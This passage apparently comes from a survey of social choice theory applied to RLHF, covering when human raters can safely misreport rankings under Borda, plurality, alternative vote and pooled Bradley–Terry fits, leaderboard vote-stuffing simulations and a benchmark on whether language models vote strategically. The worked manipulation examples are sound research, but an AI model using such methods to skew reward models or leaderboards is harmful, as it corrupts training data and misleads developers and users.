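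Ruth is extremely cautious in this model, since she stays honest if lying would hurt her under even one possible profile, however unlikely. Less cautious raters would lie at least as often, so an impossibility theorem about raters like her is strong, but a guarantee that covers only such raters is weak.

### A safe lie under the alternative vote

Gori gives an example with five raters and the alternative vote (instant runoff). Ruth ranks a first, b second and c third. Of the other four, one prefers a to b, one prefers a to c, and two prefer b to c.

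The margins among these four are M(a, b) = −2, M(b, c) = 0 and M(c, a) = 2. By the equations above, one more rater holds cba than abc, one more holds bca than acb, and equally many hold cab and bac. Ruth can therefore be sure that one of the four holds cba and another holds bca. The remaining two hold opposite rankings, and there are three ways to choose these:

| The other four raters | If Ruth reports abc | If Ruth reports bca |
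|---|---|---|
| cba, bca, and the pair acb, bca | c drops out and b beats a by 3 to 2 | b wins with three first places |
| cba, bca, and the pair abc, cba | b drops out and **c** beats a by 3 to 2 | a drops out and **b** beats c by 3 to 2 |
| cba, bca, and the pair bac, cab | a drops out and b beats c by 3 to 2 | b wins with three first places |

In two of the three profiles, b wins whether she lies or not. In the other, her lie makes b, her second choice, win instead of c, her last. The lie therefore can't hurt her, whichever profile is the true one, and it might help. So the alternative vote is not WMG-strategy-proof, at least for five raters and three alternatives.

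A small change in the tallies makes the same lie risky. Suppose two of the other four prefer a to b instead of one, and the other tallies stay the same. Ruth now knows that the four include one bca, one cab and two opposite rankings, but she doesn't know which opposite pair it is. If the pair is abc and cba, she faces the profile from Gori's earlier runoff example, in which a false report improved the result from c to b. If the pair is acb and bca and she reports honestly, c drops out, its supporter moves to a, and her favourite, a, beats b by three to two. If she reports bca instead, b wins at once with three first places. A cautious Ruth would therefore tell the truth. Gori notes that her other lies don't help either. Reporting bac carries the same risk, and reporting acb, cab or cba never gives her a better result than honesty.

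### Which rules are safe against such raters

Gori states three results in the 2021 article:

- Some rules are Pareto-optimal, WMG-strategy-proof and non-dictatorial.
- With three or more alternatives, no Pareto-optimal and WMG-strategy-proof rule is anonymous.
- With three alternatives, every Pareto-optimal rule that is also safe against coalitions with this limited knowledge is dictatorial.

The 2019 draft proved only the anonymity result. It left open whether, for three or more alternatives and three or more raters, any WMG-strategy-proof rule could be both onto and non-dictatorial. The answer was already clear for two raters, because a single other rater's tallies reveal her whole ranking. WMG-strategy-proofness is then the same as strategy-proofness, and the only onto rules that satisfy it are dictatorships.

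With three raters, a simple rule has all the properties in the existence result. It picks Sam's favourite if Ruth ranks a above b, and Tess's favourite if Ruth ranks b above a. No rater is a dictator, and the rule is Pareto-optimal because it always returns some rater's favourite.

Sam and Tess have no reason to lie, because each of them either gets their favourite by telling the truth or has no effect on the outcome. Ruth could gain by lying if she knew both of their rankings. Suppose she ranks abc, Sam ranks c first and Tess ranks a first. An honest report gives her c, but reporting bac would give her a.

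If Ruth knows only the tallies, she can't tell whether Sam and Tess hold these rankings or have them swapped. If they are swapped, her honest report gives her a and the lie gives her c. Every lie that could help Ruth could hurt her in the same way, so the rule is WMG-strategy-proof. The argument holds for any number of alternatives, and also if we add raters whom the rule ignores.

But this protection fails if Ruth learns anything about who holds which ranking, or if she is willing to gamble. If she thinks Tess is more likely than Sam to share her taste, she has a good reason to choose Tess, whichever of a and b she prefers. The rule also pools preferences poorly, since it uses only one comparison by Ruth and one other rater's favourite.

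#### Why equal treatment removes the protection

This rule keeps Ruth honest because swapping Sam's and Tess's rankings changes the result but not the tallies. Under an anonymous rule, such a swap never changes the result, so it doesn't matter that Ruth doesn't know who gave which ranking. She is then uncertain only about the opposite pairs among the others.

Gori's proof avoids this uncertainty by using profiles in which no two raters hold opposite rankings. Suppose an anonymous rule for three alternatives is Pareto-optimal and WMG-strategy-proof. In these profiles, the tallies determine how many of the other raters hold each ranking, which is all an anonymous rule uses about them. Ruth can therefore work out the result of every report she might make. If a lie helped her in one profile that fits the tallies, it would help her in all of them, which WMG-strategy-proofness forbids. So on these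 profiles the rule is strategy-proof in the ordinary sense.

Gori's version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for profiles without opposite rankings implies that the rule has a dictator on those profiles. Suppose the dictator is Ruth, who ranks abc while Sam ranks bac. Then a wins. If Ruth and Sam swap rankings, b wins, but an anonymous rule would still have to choose a. The assumed rule therefore can't exist.

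Gori extends the result from three alternatives to more by having every rater rank the extra ones last, in the same order. By Pareto-optimality, none of them can win. Raters can also see from the tallies that everyone agrees about these alternatives, so they add no uncertainty. A suitable rule for ten alternatives would therefore produce one for three, which can't exist.

The theorem assumes that the rule is Pareto-optimal, not just onto. The two conditions are equivalent for strategy-proof rules, but the proof relies on the fact that even fully informed raters can't gain by misreporting, so it doesn't automatically carry over to raters who know only how the others split on each pair.

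#### Coalitions

If several raters can coordinate their reports, even the rule in which Ruth chooses between Sam and Tess fails. Suppose Ruth and Sam both rank bac. Ruth's honest report puts Tess in charge, and if Tess ranks c first, c wins. If Ruth reports abc instead, Sam is in charge and their shared favourite, b, wins. They take no risk with this lie, because b wins whatever Tess reports.

Gori's coalition theorem also rules out every other non-dictatorial, Pareto-optimal rule for three alternatives, but it doesn't settle the question for four or more.

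*Corrigendum to "Manipulation of social choice functions under incomplete information"* (Gori, 2022) replaces one incorrect lemma in the 2021 article and discusses the effect on the other results. Neither the existence of such rules nor the anonymity theorem depends on that lemma. The rule with Ruth, Sam and Tess is easy to check directly, and the 2019 draft contains a complete proof of the anonymity theorem. The coalition theorem should be read together with the correction.

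### Under a pairwise rule, the tallies are enough

Pooled training uses a pairwise rule, so its result depends only on the raters' combined tallies, which are the others' tallies plus Ruth's own comparisons. If she knows the others' tallies, she can calculate the result of any report she might make, just as she could if she knew every ranking.

Suppose, then, that F is a pairwise rule and that reporting q′ instead of q would help Ruth when the others report p. For any other list p′ with the same tallies as p,

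F(q, p′) = F(q, p) and F(q′, p′) = F(q′, p).

So the lie helps her by the same amount in every profile that fits the tallies. Gori notes in the 2019 draft that WMG-strategy-proofness and strategy-proofness are therefore the same condition for pairwise rules.

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every onto, non-dictatorial pairwise rule for three or more alternatives lets some rater gain by misreporting. A rater who knows only the tallies can therefore find this misreport and be certain that it helps. Swapping raters' rankings doesn't change the tallies, so every pairwise rule is anonymous and, with two or more raters, non-dictatorial.

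Under the alternative vote, Ruth could not be sure her lie would help, because it changed the result in only one of three profiles. A pairwise rule removes this uncertainty. In the four-response example, the rater who buried b under Borda's rule needed to know only the tallies.

The argument also holds when the output is a lottery or a ranking instead of a single winner. Ruth can still use the tallies to calculate the output for each report she could make, then choose the report whose output she likes best. The maximal lotteries that Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose depend only on the tallies, so the known ways to manipulate them require no other information.

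In the idealised case where the fitted rewards follow the Borda scores, a rater needs even less information. Predicted wins equal observed wins at the best fit, so Ruth can recover the other raters' Borda scores from a reward model fitted to their labels. For each response, she adds up the predicted chances of beating every other response and multiplies the sum by the number of other raters. A developer who lets raters see the current rewards before they label may therefore be giving them all the information they need.

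To use the tallies, Ruth must also know the training method, including which pairs raters compare and how strong any penalty is. For a neural reward model, she would need to repeat or approximate the fit for each report she considers. But for a given method and amount of computing power, knowing the others' full rankings would not help her more than the tallies do.

### Which pooling methods are pairwise rules

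If a training loss adds one term for each label, and that term depends only on which response won and which lost, then the total loss and the best fit depend only on the tallies of how often each response beat each other one. Most training losses meet this condition. When the data contain several prompts, the condition applies to each prompt separately. This ignores the random order in which training visits the labels, which can slightly affect the final model.

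| Method | Pairwise rule? | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to all labels | yes | number of wins on each pair |
| Direct Preference Optimization on all labels | yes | number of wins on each pair |
| Majority label on each pair, then a fit | yes | which response leads on each pair |
| Maximal lottery | yes | margin on each pair |
| Separate reward model for each rater | no | each rater's labels as a whole |
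| Median of the raters' scores | no | how the scores for each response are spread |
| Rater weights that depend on past labels | no | who gave which label |
| Random dictatorship | no | each rater's favourite |

A pooled Bradley–Terry model passes the test even if its rewards are linear or come from a neural network. Such a model may not follow the Borda scores, but it is still a pairwise rule.

*Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) uses the economist Peter Fishburn's classification of voting rules. Rules in his class C1, such as Copeland's, need only the majority's choice on each pair, while those in C2 also need the size of the margins. Gori applies the label C2 to both groups, and the argument about the tallies covers both. Under a C1 rule, though, a single rater can change the result only if some pair is close enough for her vote to change the majority.

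#### Why separate reward models are different

Methods that estimate a reward function for each rater, such as MaxMin-RLHF, require a record of which labels came from the same person. Suppose each rater values her favourite at 1, her second choice at 0.6 and her last choice at 0, and the method maximises the value for the worst-off rater. If two raters rank the options abc and cba, the method chooses b, which both value at 0.6. If they rank them acb and bca, it chooses c, which both now value at 0.6. Every pair is tied 1–1 in both cases, so nobody could predict the result from the tallies alone.

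Averaging the separate rewards isn't a pairwise rule either. Suppose two raters each compare a with b ten times, and a wins 14 of the 20 comparisons. If a won seven times with each rater, the fitted lead of a over b is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, for both. If it won nine times with one and five times with the other, the leads are ln 9 and 0, which average about 1.10. A pooled fit gives 0.85 in both cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions other fine-tuning schemes that aggregate several participants' reward models, and these also need more than the tallies.

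Rater weights also break the link between the tallies and the model, because identical tallies can produce different models depending on whose labels they contain. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a platform that collects feedback over many rounds and pools it with weights, where a worker's feedback can affect her later influence. Fixed weights make less difference. If a developer always counts Ruth's labels twice, a rater who knows the weighted tallies is as well informed as one who knows the ordinary tallies under an unweighted rule.

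A method that isn't a pairwise rule can still be vulnerable to a rater who knows the tallies. One example is the method that helps the worst-off rater and assigns the values 1, 0.6 and 0 by position. With a fixed tie-breaking order, it is anonymous. It is also Pareto-optimal, because if every rater prefers x to y, the worst-off rater gets more from x than from y. By Gori's theorem, some rater therefore has a safe lie for some tallies. The theorem doesn't apply directly if raters also report how strong their preferences are, because their reports are then no longer rankings.

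#### An apparent exception

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) concludes that RLHF converges to a strategy-proof rule that votes on each issue separately, in the limit where labelers choose deterministically and so can lie about which response they prefer but not about how strongly. This seems to conflict with the above, but the paper presents it as a complement to the finding of Kleine Buening and colleagues that RLHF is not strategy-proof when labels are random and labelers can exaggerate.

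Deterministic labels alone can't explain the difference. The rater who buried b under Borda's rule also labelled every pair consistently, and she still gained by lying. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a non-dictatorial rule with three or more possible results can be strategy-proof only if raters' preferences over those results are restricted. Voting separately on each issue is strategy-proof when a rater's view on one issue doesn't depend on how the others turn out, but it doesn't protect a developer whose raters may rank the finished models in any order, as the Condorcet cycle with Ruth, Sam and Tess showed for linked votes.

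### When a rater knows the tallies only roughly

Knowing the exact tallies still takes a lot of information, so Gori also considers a rater who knows only that each pair's tally lies in a range of t consecutive numbers. With five raters, between zero and four of the others can prefer a to b. If t = 1, Ruth knows the exact tally. If t = 3, she might know that it is between one and three, and if t = 5, she knows nothing about it. The width t is the same for every pair.

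Gori's index is the largest width at which some rater has a safe lie, or 0 if the rule is WMG-strategy-proof. If a safe lie exists at one width, one also exists at every smaller width, so the index is a threshold. A higher index means that a rater needs less information about the tallies to lie safely.

Gori calculated the index by computer for five rules with five raters, three alternatives and alphabetical tie-breaking:

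| Rule | Index |
|---|---|
| Borda | 3 |
| Simpson, also called maximin | 3 |
| Alternative vote | 2 |
| Plurality | 2 |
| Negative plurality (the alternative with fewest last places wins) | 2 |

The following case shows how little a rater needs to know to benefit from lying under Borda's rule. Ruth ranks abc. She knows that between one and three of the other four raters prefer a to b, at least two prefer a to c, and at least two prefer b to c. If she reports acb, c gets at most 4 points from the others and 1 from her. Response a gets at least 3 from the others and 2 from her, so at worst a ties with c at 5 and wins the tie. Since c can't win, her lie matters only because it takes a point from b, which can change the winner from b to a but never from a to b.

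For example, the lie helps Ruth if the others' rankings are abc, bac, cba and cba. An honest report gives b 6 points, a 5 and c 4. After the lie, all three have 5 points and a wins the tie. Ruth knows only as much here as she would from a poll of the four others with a margin of error of one person, or 25 percentage points, but that is enough for her to know that c is too weak to win.

Gori also gives an example in which the alternative vote has a safe lie at width 2. Ruth again ranks abc. She knows that three or four of the others prefer a to b, at most one prefers a to c, and one or two prefer b to c. Six combinations of rankings fit these ranges. In all six, her last choice, c, wins if she is honest, so no lie can give her a worse result. If she reports bca, the result changes only when the others' rankings are abc, bca, cab and cab, and then her second choice, b, wins instead.

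None of the five rules has an index of 4 or 5, so with a range of four numbers, every lie that might help under these rules might also hurt. Gori calls the finding that Borda and Simpson can still be manipulated at width 3 "a strong and quite unexpected result". The calculation covers only five raters and three alternatives, so it doesn't show how precise a rater's information would have to be in a larger group.

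The index covers only one kind of information, so it doesn't rank the rules by how easy they are to manipulate in general. Borda and Simpson are pairwise rules, so the tallies are exactly what a rater needs to manipulate them. Plurality depends on first places, which are hard to infer from the tallies. Nurmi considered plurality the most vulnerable rule, because a voter can manipulate it knowing only how many first places each alternative has. A developer therefore makes lying easier under Borda's rule by publishing pairwise win rates, and under plurality by publishing the number of first places.

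## Raters who know less than the pairwise tallies, and how raters behave

A typical rater sees a sample of pairs and never learns how the others labelled them. Gori's results don't apply to her, because they cover raters who know the pairwise tallies, exactly or within a range. She may still learn something about the others' preferences if the developer publishes each response's score, or if she gives the current model the prompt and sees which answer it produces. Theorists have studied how much of this information she needs before she has a safe lie, one that might help her and can't hurt her.

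### Polls of scores

Reijngoud and Endriss (2012), in *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, imagine that every rater first answers a poll honestly. The developer then publishes a summary of the answers, which may give every alternative's score, only the winner, or nothing. Each rater considers every profile that fits both the summary and her own answer. A lie is safe if it helps in at least one of these profiles and hurts in none. If a rule allows a safe lie under one summary, it also allows one under any more detailed summary, because the extra detail splits the possible profiles into smaller groups. The lie is still safe in any group that contains a profile where it helps.

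One of their theorems extends the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. With three or more alternatives, any onto, non-dictatorial rule allows a safe lie whenever a rater can work out from the summary the result of every report she could make. The pairwise tallies are enough for any pairwise rule. The scores are enough for Borda and plurality, because a rater can subtract the points she gave and add the points any other ranking would give.

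Veselova's *Does Incomplete Information Reduce Manipulability?* (2016) shows that as many profiles are manipulable under such a summary as under full information. For three raters and three responses, the same 36 profiles are manipulable under plurality whether raters have full information or see only how many first places each response received.

Some summaries are less useful for lying than they seem. A rater who sees the scores from each round of an instant runoff still can't tell what would happen if her report changed which response drops out first. A cautious rater who sees only which response wins each majority contest, without the margins, has no safe lie under plurality in groups of more than ten, because she can't infer the plurality winner. Under maximin, however, the same list gives some raters a safe lie if the number of raters is even.

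### When a rater learns only the winner

Tess, who ranks cba, needed very little information for her lie under plurality. Suppose she knows only that a wins if she votes honestly. Since a is her last choice, no lie can make the result worse for her, and voting for b might help.

It matters whether the poll includes the rater's own vote. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, assume that a rater learns who leads before she votes, so the poll excludes her vote. If Tess knows only that a leads among the other two raters, with ties going to a, one of them may have voted for c. Her honest vote for c would then make c win, and voting for b would lose that chance. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that most rules resist manipulation by a cautious rater who knows only the current leader.

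Reijngoud and Endriss include the rater's own vote and find instead that, with three or more alternatives and four or more raters, every points rule that gives first place more points than second allows a safe lie. A rater who tries the current model before labelling may be in either situation, depending on whether the developer trained it on her earlier labels.

Negative plurality resists manipulation better. Under this rule, a rater effectively votes against the response she ranks last, and if she votes against a response other than her least favorite, her least favorite may win. The table shows when a cautious rater can lie safely under three points rules, assuming fixed tie-breaking, m ≥ 3 responses and at least 2m − 2 raters.

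| What the rater learns | Borda | Plurality | Negative plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alternative's score | yes | yes | yes |
| The winner, with her honest vote included | yes | yes | no |
| Nothing | no | no | no |

The results change if the developer leaves ties open. Berzi and colleagues study the same three rules when they return all tied winners and a rater foresees only the winning set. She counts one set as better than another only if every member of the first is at least as good for her as every member of the second. With two alternatives, nobody can gain by lying under any of these rules, even with full information. With three or more, the number of raters matters:

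| Rule | Alternatives | Raters | Can a fully informed rater gain? | Is there a safe lie for one who foresees only the winning set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 3 or more | 2 or more | yes | yes |
| Plurality | 3 or more | 2 or 3 | no | no |
| Plurality | 3 or more | 4 or more | yes | yes |
| Negative plurality | 3 | 4, 7, 10 and so on | yes | no |
| Negative plurality | 3 | any other number | yes | yes |
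| Negative plurality | 4 or more | fewer than m − 1 | no | no |
| Negative plurality | 4 or more | m − 1 or more | yes | no |

The odd pattern for negative plurality with three alternatives comes from how last places can be divided among them. Suppose Ruth ranks abc and foresees a tie between a and b. With five raters, either c has three last places and a and b have one each, or c has all five. If Ruth puts b last instead of c, a wins alone in both cases, which she prefers to the tie. With four raters, c may have only two last places, while a and b have one each. Her lie would then produce a tie between a and c, which isn't at least as good for her as the tie between a and b.

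With four or more alternatives, the protection depends on how reluctant such a rater is to compare sets. Suppose six raters judge four responses, and Ruth, who ranks abcd, foresees a three-way tie between a, b and c. She can always reduce the tie to a and b by putting c last. Her strict standard doesn't count this as an improvement, because b is in the new set and a, which she prefers to b, is in the old one. But a rater who expects the developer to draw one of the tied responses at random would prefer to remove c. Berzi and colleagues prove that under a standard that allows this comparison, negative plurality gives some rater a safe lie unless m divides k − 1. Relying on their positive results for this rule is therefore risky.

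### When a rater knows nothing about the others

Under most common rules, a cautious rater who knows nothing about the others' reports stays honest. Any false ranking puts some response y above a response x that she prefers. For all she knows, the others are almost evenly split between x and y and rank everything else far below. In that case, her lie would change the winner from x to y.

Conitzer and colleagues state this result for Borda, for any points rule when there are at least 6(m − 2) other raters, and for any rule that returns the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Reijngoud and Endriss lower the bound for points rules to 2m − 2 raters in total. They also show that the claim about Condorcet winners can fail when the number of raters is even. Their counterexample is a rule for four raters that returns the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise whatever the first rater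 ranks last. If that rater ranks abc, she can safely report acb, because when there is no Condorcet winner she gets b instead of c.

The bound on the number of raters is a problem for preference data because with 50 responses to a prompt, 2m − 2 is 98, and developers rarely ask that many people about one prompt. Suppose two raters judge five responses under negative plurality, ties go to the alphabetically earliest response, and Ruth ranks the responses bcade. If she honestly puts e last, a wins unless the other rater puts a last, in which case b wins. If she puts a last, b wins unless the other rater puts b last, in which case c wins. She prefers both b and c to a, so the lie is safe even though she knows nothing about the other rater.

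### Why less information can mean more lies

If a rule allows safe lies, giving raters more information never eliminates them all, but it can reduce the number of profiles in which one is available. Veselova measures the share of profiles in which at least one rater has a safe lie, treating all profiles as equally likely. Under plurality, when raters know only the winner, this share approaches 100% as the number of raters grows.

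In a large group, somebody almost always ranks the winner last and, like Tess, has nothing to lose by lying. Suppose 15 raters rank three responses, six put the winner first, and each of the other nine is equally likely to rank it second or last. The chance that nobody ranks it last is then 1 in 512. With full information, most of the raters who rank it last would see that their votes can't change the result, so they would have no reason to lie.

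In Veselova's computations for three responses and up to 15 raters, the share of profiles containing a rater with a safe lie also came close to 100% for Borda, runoff and instant runoff. The share is exactly 100% under Borda when three raters rank three responses, know only which response wins each majority contest, and judge tied sets by their worst member first.

Under Copeland's rule, by contrast, a rater who knows only the winners has no safe lie when there are three responses, the number of raters is odd, and raters judge tied sets by their best member first. Lying can't stop a rater's last choice from winning, just as it can't under the lottery rule that draws evenly when there is no Condorcet winner. If her second choice wins alone, any lie that might replace it with a three-way tie might also make her last choice win.

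These shares overstate the danger, because a safe lie may have almost no chance of working. If Tess knows only that a wins and considers all rankings by the other two raters equally likely, voting for b works with probability 2/3. But Veselova proves that under plurality the chance of success tends to zero as the group grows. A small deterrent, such as the effort of working out a lie or the fear of failing a quality check, could then keep a rater honest.

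A rater may also worry that others will lie. Suppose six raters vote under plurality, two each with the rankings abc, bca and cba, and a wins the tie. The bca raters can vote for c and the cba raters for b, and each of these lies is safe in the sense used so far. If all four lie, b and c exchange supporters and a still wins. But if one cba rater stays honest while the other three lie, c gets three votes and wins. If she lied too, a would win instead of c, her favourite. In *Simultaneous manipulation under incomplete information*, Veselova and Karabekyan consider raters who allow for such lies. They prove that if these raters know only the winner, then for any number of alternatives, they have no safe lie under points rules once the group is large enough.

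Raters can also react to a series of polls, much as they might react to successive versions of a model. Reijngoud and Endriss simulated this for plurality voting with 50 raters and five alternatives, letting one rater at a time change her vote. When the polls gave scores, the final vote elected the Condorcet winner significantly more often than honest voting, so strategic voting can sometimes help the group. When the polls gave only the order of the alternatives, the difference was not significant, and only 38% of the simulated elections settled within 10,000 rounds.

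### Raters who act on a guess

All these results assume a rater who lies only when the lie can't hurt her. A rater who maximises expected reward, as in the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, will accept some risk if the odds are good enough.

Suppose five raters rank three responses under Borda, with ties going to the alphabetically earliest response. Ruth ranks abc and is considering whether to report acb. She thinks the other four hold one of two sets of rankings:

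| The other four raters | If Ruth reports abc | If Ruth reports acb |
|---|---|---|
| abc, bac, bac, bac | b wins with 8 points to 7 for a | a ties with b at 7 points and wins |
| abc, bca, cba, cba | b wins with 6 points to 5 for c | c wins with 6 points to 5 for b |

If Ruth is cautious, she stays honest, because in the second case the lie gives her c, her last choice. Suppose instead that she values a at 1, b at 0.5 and c at 0, and thinks the first case is 90% likely. Honesty gives her b for certain, worth 0.5. The lie gives her a with probability 0.9 and c with probability 0.1, for an expected value of 0.9, so she lies if she maximises expected value.

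More generally, let v be the value of b to her, q the chance that her lie changes the result in one of these two ways, and p the chance of the first case given that it does. Her expected gain from lying is

q · (p − v).

In a large group q may be tiny. With q = 0.02, the gain in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.008. But q doesn't affect whether the gain is positive, so a small q deters her only if lying has some drawback for her.

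Ruth can make her guess without a poll. If c contains an obvious mistake, she can expect most raters to put it last, which makes the second case unlikely. So a rater who has read the responses rarely knows as little as the theorems about uninformed raters assume. Ruth's lie also changes only her label comparing b with c, so a rater who sees only a few pairs may face much the same choice.

### Keeping the rule or the data secret

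A developer might try to discourage lying by not telling raters how their rankings are pooled. This can work when a lie that helps a rater under one rule hurts her under another. In Gori's runoff example, two of five raters rank abc and the others rank bca, cab and cba. If one of the abc raters reports bac, the runoff winner changes from c to b, which she prefers. Under Borda, honest reports give all three responses 5 points and a wins the tie, but the same lie gives b 6 points and the win, so she loses her favourite. If she can't rule out Borda and is cautious, she tells the truth. If she considers the two rules equally likely and maximises expected reward, she lies when she values b at more than the average of a and c.

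Other lies remain safe despite this uncertainty. In the earlier four-response example, two raters ranked abcd and three ranked bacd. One of the abcd raters made response a win under Borda by reporting acdb. Under plurality, instant runoff and Copeland, b wins whether she lies or not. If she knows how the others rank the responses but not which of these four rules the developer uses, she can rank b last without risk.

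Conitzer and colleagues are more optimistic about hiding the others' reports. They consider a rater who knows most of each ranking but not how some pairs compare. For Borda and maximin, deciding whether she has a safe lie is NP-hard even if each ranking has at most four unknown pairs, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Fast methods exist for plurality and for negative plurality, which they call veto.

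This is weak protection, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case as the number of alternatives grows, and with five responses a rater has only 119 false rankings to try. Conitzer and colleagues themselves note that computational difficulty seems a weak barrier against manipulation, since researchers have found that a successful lie is often easy to compute. A rater who maximises expected reward doesn't need a safe lie, because she can imagine some plausible profiles and choose the report that does best on average.

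The rule is also hard to keep secret. Anyone with access to the current model can see which answers it favours, and a rater could reasonably guess the pooled Bradley–Terry fit because it is a standard method. Hiding the rule would also prevent honest raters from checking how the developer uses their labels.

### What people and machines do

None of this shows how often raters lie. The studies below offer only indirect evidence, because their subjects weren't paid raters whose labels train a model.

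People do vote strategically under Borda's rule when they care who wins. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites research documenting effective strategic voting in Kiribati, which uses the rule in some elections. Voters in Nauru, where first place earns 1 point, second 1/2, third 1/3 and so on, use the same strategies, but apparently with much less effect. These voters know the candidates and live with the result, whereas a paid rater may never use the model she helps train.

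The study concerns public leaderboards that rank language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Fleisig and colleagues ran simulations on a public dataset of about 100,000 votes covering 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and 23 models could rise by more than ten. Gains of two or three places typically took less than 2% of the votes. The number of strategic votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so the share needed stayed about the same.

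The simulations show how far coordinated false votes could change a language model's rank, but not that anyone casts such votes. They also model someone who wants a particular model to rank higher. A rater who wants the trained model to answer differently might have a weaker motive and control far fewer labels.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for testing whether language models vote strategically. It consists of 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five alternatives, and covers five voting rules. The model is given its preferences, the voting rule and everyone else's ballots, and a program checks every ballot the model could cast. In half the elections, the model could gain by misreporting its preferences. The design calls for four models and four wordings of the instructions, or 9,600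 responses in all, but the paper reports no results from language models.

It does report that a random ballot gains a voter almost nothing on average, even in elections where some misreport would help. In those elections, a random ballot helps 22% of the time, but the average improvement is only 0.05 places in the voter's ranking, compared with 1.26 for the best ballot.

Some voting rules may be harder to learn to manipulate than others. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues summarise experiments in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote with limited information, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, and instant runoff was comparatively hard. Random ballots, however, succeeded in about 13% of the manipulable elections under Borda and 30% under instant runoff. These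 results are compatible because the share of ballots that would work in an election doesn't determine how easily a voter with limited information can predict which ones will.

Developers who look for strategic raters must also allow for ordinary inconsistency. An honest Bradley–Terry rater who marks one response in a pair as better 73% of the time will contradict herself on about 39% of such pairs if she labels them twice. A test that treated contradictions as strategic would often flag her and would miss a rater who lies consistently.

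## What strategy-proofness costs, and median rules that lower the cost

A developer who worries about strategic raters could switch to a strategy-proof training method such as random dictatorship. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, every strategy-proof method has a worst case in which it achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible social welfare (the average of the raters' true rewards). They also propose a median-based method that does much better, but only if the raters' preferences and the available policies meet certain conditions.

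### Why the worst case is 1/k

The proof turns an election into a training problem. It uses four or more responses to one prompt and gives each response its own feature, so that a rater can attach any reward to any response. Each rater's ranking becomes a reward function that assigns 1 to her first choice, 1 − ε to her second, and almost 0 to the others, where ε is a tiny positive number. A strategy-proof training method that always returns a single response works as a strategy-proof voting rule on these rankings.

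At least three responses must be able to win. If two responses could never win, the rule would return something nearly worthless whenever all the raters ranked those two at the top, and its share of the best welfare would be close to zero. With three or more possible winners, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, so the rule has a dictator.

Suppose the dictator is Ruth, who ranks abcd, while the other four raters rank bcda. With ε = 0.01, the responses have these rewards:

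| Response | Reward to Ruth | Reward to each of the other four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.99 | 1 | 0.998 |
| c | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.794 |
| d | 0 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

The method returns a, which has an average reward of 0.2. Ruth hardly cares whether she gets a or b, but b would give an average of 0.998. As ε shrinks, the loss in average reward approaches 0.8 in this example, and (k − 1)/k with k raters.

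A method could avoid this loss by taking into account how weakly Ruth prefers a to b. But if admitting a weak preference made a rater lose her favourite, she would claim a strong one.

### Policies that use chance

Kleine Buening and colleagues treat every strategy-proof rule for randomised policies as a mixture of dictatorships and rules that can return only two fixed alternatives. Gibbard's theorem also allows a rule that draws a rater at random and then chooses evenly between her top two responses. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, each rater has a different favourite and all share the same second choice. This rule returns the shared choice half the time, so with five raters it gets about 60% of the best welfare instead of 20%. Gibbard's theorem also doesn't cover every method that uses the strength of raters' preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice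 Structure of Alignment* notes that nobody has explicitly described all strategy-proof rules for raters who compare lotteries by expected value.

The bound still holds, and a shorter argument than theirs proves it without Gibbard's theorem. Suppose each of k raters values a different response at 0.01 and everything else at zero. The probabilities of these k responses add up to at most 1, so at least one rater, say Tess, gets hers with probability at most 1/k. If Tess's value for it rises from 0.01 to 1, that probability can't change, because in both cases she only wants to make her response as likely as possible and would submit whichever report gave it the higher probability.

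The best policy now always returns Tess's response and earns a total reward of 1. With five raters, the strategy-proof method gets at most 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208. Replacing 0.01 with smaller values brings this upper bound as close to 1/5 as we like.

This argument needs at least as many responses as raters. If there are fewer, choosing at random can help. A developer who ignores the raters and picks one of m responses at random gets the best one with probability 1/m, so the expected welfare is at least 1/m of the best possible if no reward is negative. With four responses and 100 raters, that is a quarter, whereas a strategy-proof method that never randomises can fall to a hundredth.

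Some lotteries that use the raters' reports guarantee more than 1/m. *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2019) compares strategy-proof lotteries with range voting, in which raters score every alternative on a common scale and the highest total wins. It describes a lottery that guarantees a share of order m^(−2/3) of what range voting would achieve with honest scores, up from an earlier guarantee of order m^(−3/4). Ignoring constant factors, these shares are 1/100 and about 1/178 for 1,000 responses. But a language model can produce far more responses than any developer has raters, so guarantees that shrink with m are of limited use unless the developer first shortlists some responses.

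All these results compare a method's total reward with the highest possible total, in the worst case. *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) uses the same measure but calls it "arguably ad hoc". The measure assumes that a reward of 1 means the same for every rater.

### What random dictatorship guarantees

If no reward is negative, random dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k of the best welfare. The following derivation is independent of the proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues. Let rᵢ(π) be rater i's expected reward from policy π, let πᵢ be her favourite policy, and let π* be the policy with the highest total reward. If each rater has a 1/k chance of being the dictator, the expected total reward is

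(1/k) Σᵢ Σⱼ rⱼ(πᵢ) ≥ (1/k) Σᵢ rᵢ(πᵢ) ≥ (1/k) Σᵢ rᵢ(π*).

The first step drops everyone's reward except the dictator's, which can only lower the sum because no reward is negative. The second holds because each rater likes her favourite policy at least as much as π*. The last expression is 1/k of the best total. So if the guarantee must hold for all non-negative rewards and any number of responses, no strategy-proof method can achieve a better guarantee.

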